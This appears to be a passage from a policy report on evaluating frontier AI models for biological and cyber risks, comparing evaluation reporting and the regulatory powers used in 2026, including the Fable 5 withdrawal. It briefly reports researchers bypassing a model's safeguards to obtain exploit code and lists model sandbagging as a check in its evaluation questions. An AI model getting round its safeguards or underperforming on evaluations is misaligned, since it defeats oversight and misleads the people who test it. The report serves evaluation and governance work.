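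Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This reversed the usual burden of proof, so evaluators did not have to show that a model was dangerous, and a developer could not use its uncertainty as a reason to apply weaker protections.

Anthropic had specific reasons for concern. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold, so the rule still distinguished between the two new models at this stage. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was worried that a novice terrorist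 could use the model to make a much more destructive weapon.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the evaluations of Opus 4 supported Anthropic's decision to take precautions. The evaluations did not establish that the model could help a beginner make a weapon, but Anthropic's rule required precautions as long as that possibility remained open. The later laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit for beginners, so the precautions may have been unnecessary, though the trial was too small to settle the matter.

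The rule let Anthropic act without waiting for such a trial, whose results came out nine months after the release. It also gave the company practice in running the protections before it was sure it needed them. The drawbacks seemed bearable. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs required more computing and blocked some legitimate questions, but they covered a narrow range of subjects, and the company could exempt researchers it had vetted. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

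A precaution taken for one AI model can become a standing requirement for new models without anybody establishing that the danger is real. According to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a commentary on Anthropic's documents, Opus 4 became a practical reference point, and models with similar or greater general ability received the same safeguards. New flagship models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so a rule like this would cover most of them.

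In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but those tests could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. The company had also hoped its thresholds would help build agreement about AI risks, but because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak case for other companies to act. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's rewritten policy as putting less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

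A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is a reasonable basis for precautions that impose little burden and can be reversed. It is a poor way to rank models, because it covers both a model that narrowly failed a demanding test and one that nobody has tested properly. A regulator could ask the developer what evidence would settle the question and when that evidence will be ready. The uncertainty can sometimes be resolved quickly. In 2026, OpenAI was unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and less than a month later it concluded that Astra had.

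### Who ran the test, and whether results compare

Developers can report different scores on what looks like the same test because they ran different versions of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the safety documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test.

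OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test in which they had to choose a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave the two models the harder version it recommends, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who saw only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

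Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so that comparison was not fair.

Reed and colleagues checked the three documents against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). All three documents fell short on the same seven of the standard's 23 criteria. For example, none included full details of how the evaluators had elicited the model's abilities, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The documents came out before the standard did, and Reed and colleagues had chosen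 them partly because they were unusually detailed. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a clear account of a bad test can score well.

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological test results are hard to compare across developers because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The EU's requirements leave them considerable freedom over all three. GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format.

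GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the public version of a model. Developers increasingly offer approved scientists a version with looser safeguards, and testing the public version reveals little about what someone could do with the less restricted one. The regulator also has limited information about how developers respond when they discover a new biological risk before or after release.

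Safeguard results are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how those of different companies compare. It proposes shared tests and separate results for each version a developer offers. It also proposes that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless questions, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

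A common format would help a regulator see why two results differ. But as NTI points out, good reporting cannot establish that two methods measure the same ability. That requires running the same test on both models under the same conditions. The EU has begun to pay for tests of its own. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a group that includes GovAI and SaferAI.

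A regulator with its own tests depends less on developers, who have an obvious interest in the result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Assessors' independence from one another also matters. SecureBio helped to create a leading virology test, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and has worked for both the American and European authorities. Its experience is valuable, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, several assessments that appear separate may also miss it.

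### What to ask of an evaluation report

A list of questions cannot replace judgement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a developer can complete a documentation checklist without showing that its evidence supports its claim. It advises assessors to ask which assumptions rule out other explanations of a result. The questions below draw on that advice, the STREAM standard, NTI's conditions and the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list.

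| Question for the developer or evaluator | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which capability, which users and which route to harm does the test concern? | The report gives a score but never connects it to a harm. |
| What result would have ruled the capability in, and what result would have ruled it out? | The evaluators chose the pass mark after seeing the scores, or no possible score would have changed the conclusion. |
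| Which version of the model did the evaluators test, with which settings and safeguards? | They tested only the public version, or an earlier one than the developer released. |
| What tools, further training, time and computing did they use to elicit its abilities? | A determined attacker could easily have done more. |
| How many attempts did the model make, and how independent were they? | The report gives a score of zero without the number of attempts or a margin of error. |
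| How did people with the relevant skill do on the same version of the test? | The experts took a different version, or the report compares the model only with the developer's older models. |
| Did anyone look for memorised answers, cheating and deliberate underperformance? | Nobody read the records of what the model did. |
| If people used the model, who were they, what did the comparison group have, and how small an effect could the trial detect? | The report treats "no significant difference" in a small trial as proof of no uplift. |
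| What has to be true for the conclusion to follow from the results? | The developer has not listed its assumptions, or nobody outside the company has reviewed them. |
| Who designed, ran and paid for the test, and did any of them disagree with the conclusion? | Outside testers had only a few days, or needed the developer's permission to publish. |
| Which details did the developer withhold for security, and who has checked them? | No independent body has seen the missing material. |
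| What change to the model, its tools or its users would make a new test necessary? | The developer treats the result as permanent. |

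## Deciding what to do about a model: legal powers and the cases of 2026

A regulator that has read an evaluation report can ask the developer for more information, run its own tests, require stronger safeguards, limit who may use the model, or stop its release. Asking for information puts little burden on the developer, so an inconclusive test result is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model seriously harms people who already depend on it, so the regulator needs strong evidence first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait for more tests.

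The choice also depends on the law. The EU's AI Office can use all five responses. California, New York and Illinois rely almost entirely on what developers tell them. No statute lets the US government approve or reject AI models. Even so, in June 2026 one company withdrew its two newest models because of a government order, and another limited a launch at the government's request.

### Who holds which power

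The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is following the rules, or if there may be a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer has to give the evaluators access. The office can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

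The EU therefore combines disclosure with official findings. Developers report their own risk assessments and serious incidents, and the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk. It can demand measures against such a risk only after its evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. A developer's admission that it "cannot rule out" a capability might justify an evaluation, but probably not a demand for new safeguards. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, so it is too early to tell how it will use them.

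The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. California can fine a developer for misleading the public about a catastrophic risk or for ignoring its own framework, but it has no procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

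New York and Illinois will follow a similar pattern from January 2027. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Audits could show that a developer has broken its own promises, but an auditor's report is not an official finding that a model is dangerous.

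The federal testing centre, CAISSI, examines what companies agree to share. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the centre's parent department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST also tasks CAISSI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task is in tension with testing, because an alarming result could strengthen the case for such regulation.

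Other federal departments have powers that Congress granted for different purposes. The Commerce Department's control over exports was the most important of these in 2026.

| Authority | Information | Tests | Safeguards | Limiting or stopping release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Can run its own | Can require them after an evaluation | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
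| CAISSI | What companies share | By agreement | Can only advise | No power |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | What companies share | By agreement, for cyber ability | No power under the order | No power under the order |
| US Commerce Department | As part of export licensing | No general power | Can make them a condition of lifting controls | Can require a licence for access by foreign nationals |
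| California | Published frameworks and reports; incidents within 15 days | No power | Developers set their own | No power |
| New York, from 2027 | Published frameworks; incidents within 72 hours | No power | Developers set their own | No power |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Similar to California and New York, with independent audits from 2028 | No power | Developers set their own | No power |

### Executive Order 14409

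President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber ability. The NSA's director consults other officials and then determines whether the model has passed the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A positive finding is official, but it means only that the model is good enough at cyber operations to deserve attention, not that it is too dangerous to release. The order does not require any action as a result.

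Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The general public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

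Thirty days is long enough for a good deal of cyber testing, since models finished AISI's hardest simulated network in hours or days, but too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novices. The benchmark does not cover biology or chemistry, so a model that gave experts substantial help with a new pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI evaluates biological and chemical risks, but the order makes no official responsible for deciding whether a model's abilities in those fields are dangerous.

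Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause does not stop officials from using other laws. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thought the NSA's director had misjudged its model could not sue on the basis of the order.

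The Congressional Research Service found that the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and software flaws would become attractive targets. Secrecy does not remove this risk, because a classified system can still leak or be attacked.

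On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House discussed it with companies the next day and had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so some sharing continues.

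The public also does not know which companies take part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. They share one underlying model. The government had already been worried by the cyber abilities of an earlier version. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

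Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. After learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

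The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

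Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the evidence as verbal and the bypass as narrow, meaning it unlocked particular behaviours but not the model's full cyber ability. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models over them would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

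Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one demonstration of an attack, and all of them could reproduce it, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift over tools already available.

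Administration officials described the problem as more serious and Anthropic as careless. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the government's request to fix the problem seriously enough. The article reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. A source close to Anthropic said that officials initially asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

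Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question. It named the models it tested, so others with access to the report could repeat the comparison. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. Accounts of how Anthropic responded come mostly from unnamed sources with opposite interests, so outsiders cannot settle that dispute.

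The order also fit the reported problem poorly. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5 and so took a tool away from the people defending important software. It restricted only foreigners, although Americans could use the bypass just as easily. Officials may have chosen an export control because it was the fastest power they had, not because nationality mattered.

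On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing significant progress in the talks, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The filter added little safety if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but it closed a real gap if the officials were right. It was aimed at one technique, and others will appear. Anthropic, rather than CAISI, told the public that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

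Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and faster reports of serious bypasses. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

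A scale like this would have helped in June, because the government and the company could have argued about particular scores. On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first criterion. But that criterion has the moving-baseline problem described earlier, because the same bypass will look less serious as other public models improve.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day the Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback.

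The concern this time was the model's ability; nobody had reported a bypass. In results OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its Critical level for cyber security.

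The company had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 80 chips running for a year, to search automatically for bypasses that would work in many settings. The government published no evidence of its own. In its announcement, OpenAI set no test result or date for ending the preview, and promised only to keep testing and to aim for a general release within weeks.

OpenAI complied with the request but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

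OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had its own reasons to be cautious about a model with much greater cyber ability. But OpenAI described the limited preview as the "strongest path" to a wider release, so it evidently expected a refusal to make the launch slower or harder.

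The two cases show different limits on what the public can learn. In the Anthropic case, the company and its critics disagreed about a piece of evidence that outsiders could not see. With GPT-5.6, there was no public claim to check, because the government never said what level of ability had prompted its request or what persuaded it to approve the launch.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics say these decisions amount to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the country now has an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency", as Roytburg and Nolan report. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school's AI lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" that relies on laws written for other purposes.

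The Center for American Progress says the June 12 directive starkly contradicts the order's clause against mandatory licensing. Strictly, the clause limits only what the order authorises, so using an older export law did not break it. The stronger objection is practical, because a developer that concludes from the clause that it may release a model without permission could still lose most of its customers overnight.

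The lack of published criteria also makes abuse hard to detect. The think tank gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's committee use the newest models before an election and denies them to the other. It does not allege that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, so without published reasons even a sound decision about Anthropic's models could look like retaliation.

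The NSA's director helps set the classified threshold and then decides which models exceed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem, which would remain even if everyone trusted the officials involved. Capability tests are easy to misread, as the earlier sections showed, and an error in a classified test could last much longer than one in a published test, which others can repeat.

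### The case for classified tests and fast action

There are also serious reasons for secrecy. Publishing a detailed cyber test can reveal unknown flaws in widely used software or show attackers which methods work. Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder for developers to game. And the NSA knows more than any company about what hostile states can already do, and a regulator needs that baseline to judge uplift.

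Speed matters because a model can reach millions of people on the day of its release. If a bypass enabled serious attacks, a regulator that spent months on hearings would act too late to prevent the damage. Developers have incentives to play down such problems, and officials may have to act before the evidence is complete. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, although it disagreed with the decision on Fable 5. The power could be necessary even if officials misjudged that case.

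In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some details secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment, so companies could work out their obligations without seeing the government's tests.

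It seems reasonable for a regulator to keep the test questions secret, since they would help attackers and dishonest developers, but to publish the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. The regulator could also state in general terms which abilities lead to a review, as several companies already do in their own frameworks. None of this would help attackers or dishonest developers very much.

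De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review a model. A published compute threshold could make this possible, unlike one based purely on ability. The classified tests would then decide the outcome.

A fast decision can also be temporary. A regulator could suspend a model at once on incomplete evidence if it had to give its reasons within days and the suspension ended unless the regulator produced more evidence. Hospitals, banks and universities that build on the model would still lose access during the suspension. De Mooy notes that Anthropic's customers had no warning in June and no way to know when the service would return.

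### The halt to CAISI's public evaluations

The government's AI-testing centre, CAISI, had been one source of public evidence. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until agencies had implemented the June order. It adds that CAISI had already published more than 40 evaluations, which gave companies and researchers a shared point of comparison.

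Budd (2026), a senator from the president's Republican Party, also raised an objection in a letter of June 26 to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security weaknesses in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

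The halt was partial. NIST has since listed assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, as well as guidance on responding to incidents and the draft guide on uplift. Its testers also worked with AISI on the published evaluation of Kimi K3. But the centre seems to have mostly stopped publishing its own separate assessments of new American models. Independent results matter most to a US regulator for these models, because they are usually the most capable and their developers publish most of the other evidence about them.

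*Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's new name, CAISSI, reflects that campaign, but the change of name did not give the centre any power to require a test.

### Proposals for a statutory process

Anthropic, the company most affected, asked for a law. Its June statement called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". De Mooy's proposals show what such a process might contain. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to restrict it. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, ranging from release to restriction, and explain their choice in writing. The developer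 could appeal to another part of government, and the public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what results.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, the developer could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The Center regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests.

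A weaker option is to require testing without giving the testers a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the rule's strength would then be limited by CAISI's staffing and tools.

Any rule that allows release when the testing deadline passes, including De Mooy's, has the same weakness. A small testing body could miss every deadline, and each model would go on sale as if it had passed. The opposite default is no better, because an understaffed agency could keep a harmless model off the market by failing to finish its tests. De Mooy's default is more reasonable if Congress also pays for enough testers. Without that money, a legal right to test might produce less evidence than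 the current voluntary agreements.

Outside assessors could provide some of the missing staff. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the classified evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This extra check would probably have to run alongside the government's own tests to fit into 30 days.

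Most of these proposals, like the order, also focus on single models. De Mooy observes that danger can come from several models working together, with tools and data that none of them had during testing. A law could require a new assessment when a developer connects an approved model to powerful tools, but regulators would need to decide who is responsible when one company builds the model and another builds the system that uses it.

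In October the administration began to consider a different approach and set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told AI companies to report incidents. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force is to carry out an accord between the White House and six leading developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

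An industry body could hire skilled testers more easily than the government and might start work long before Congress passes a law. But unless the government approved its standards and could inspect its results, companies would again be setting the thresholds for their own products, which was the least popular arrangement in the survey of specialists described earlier.
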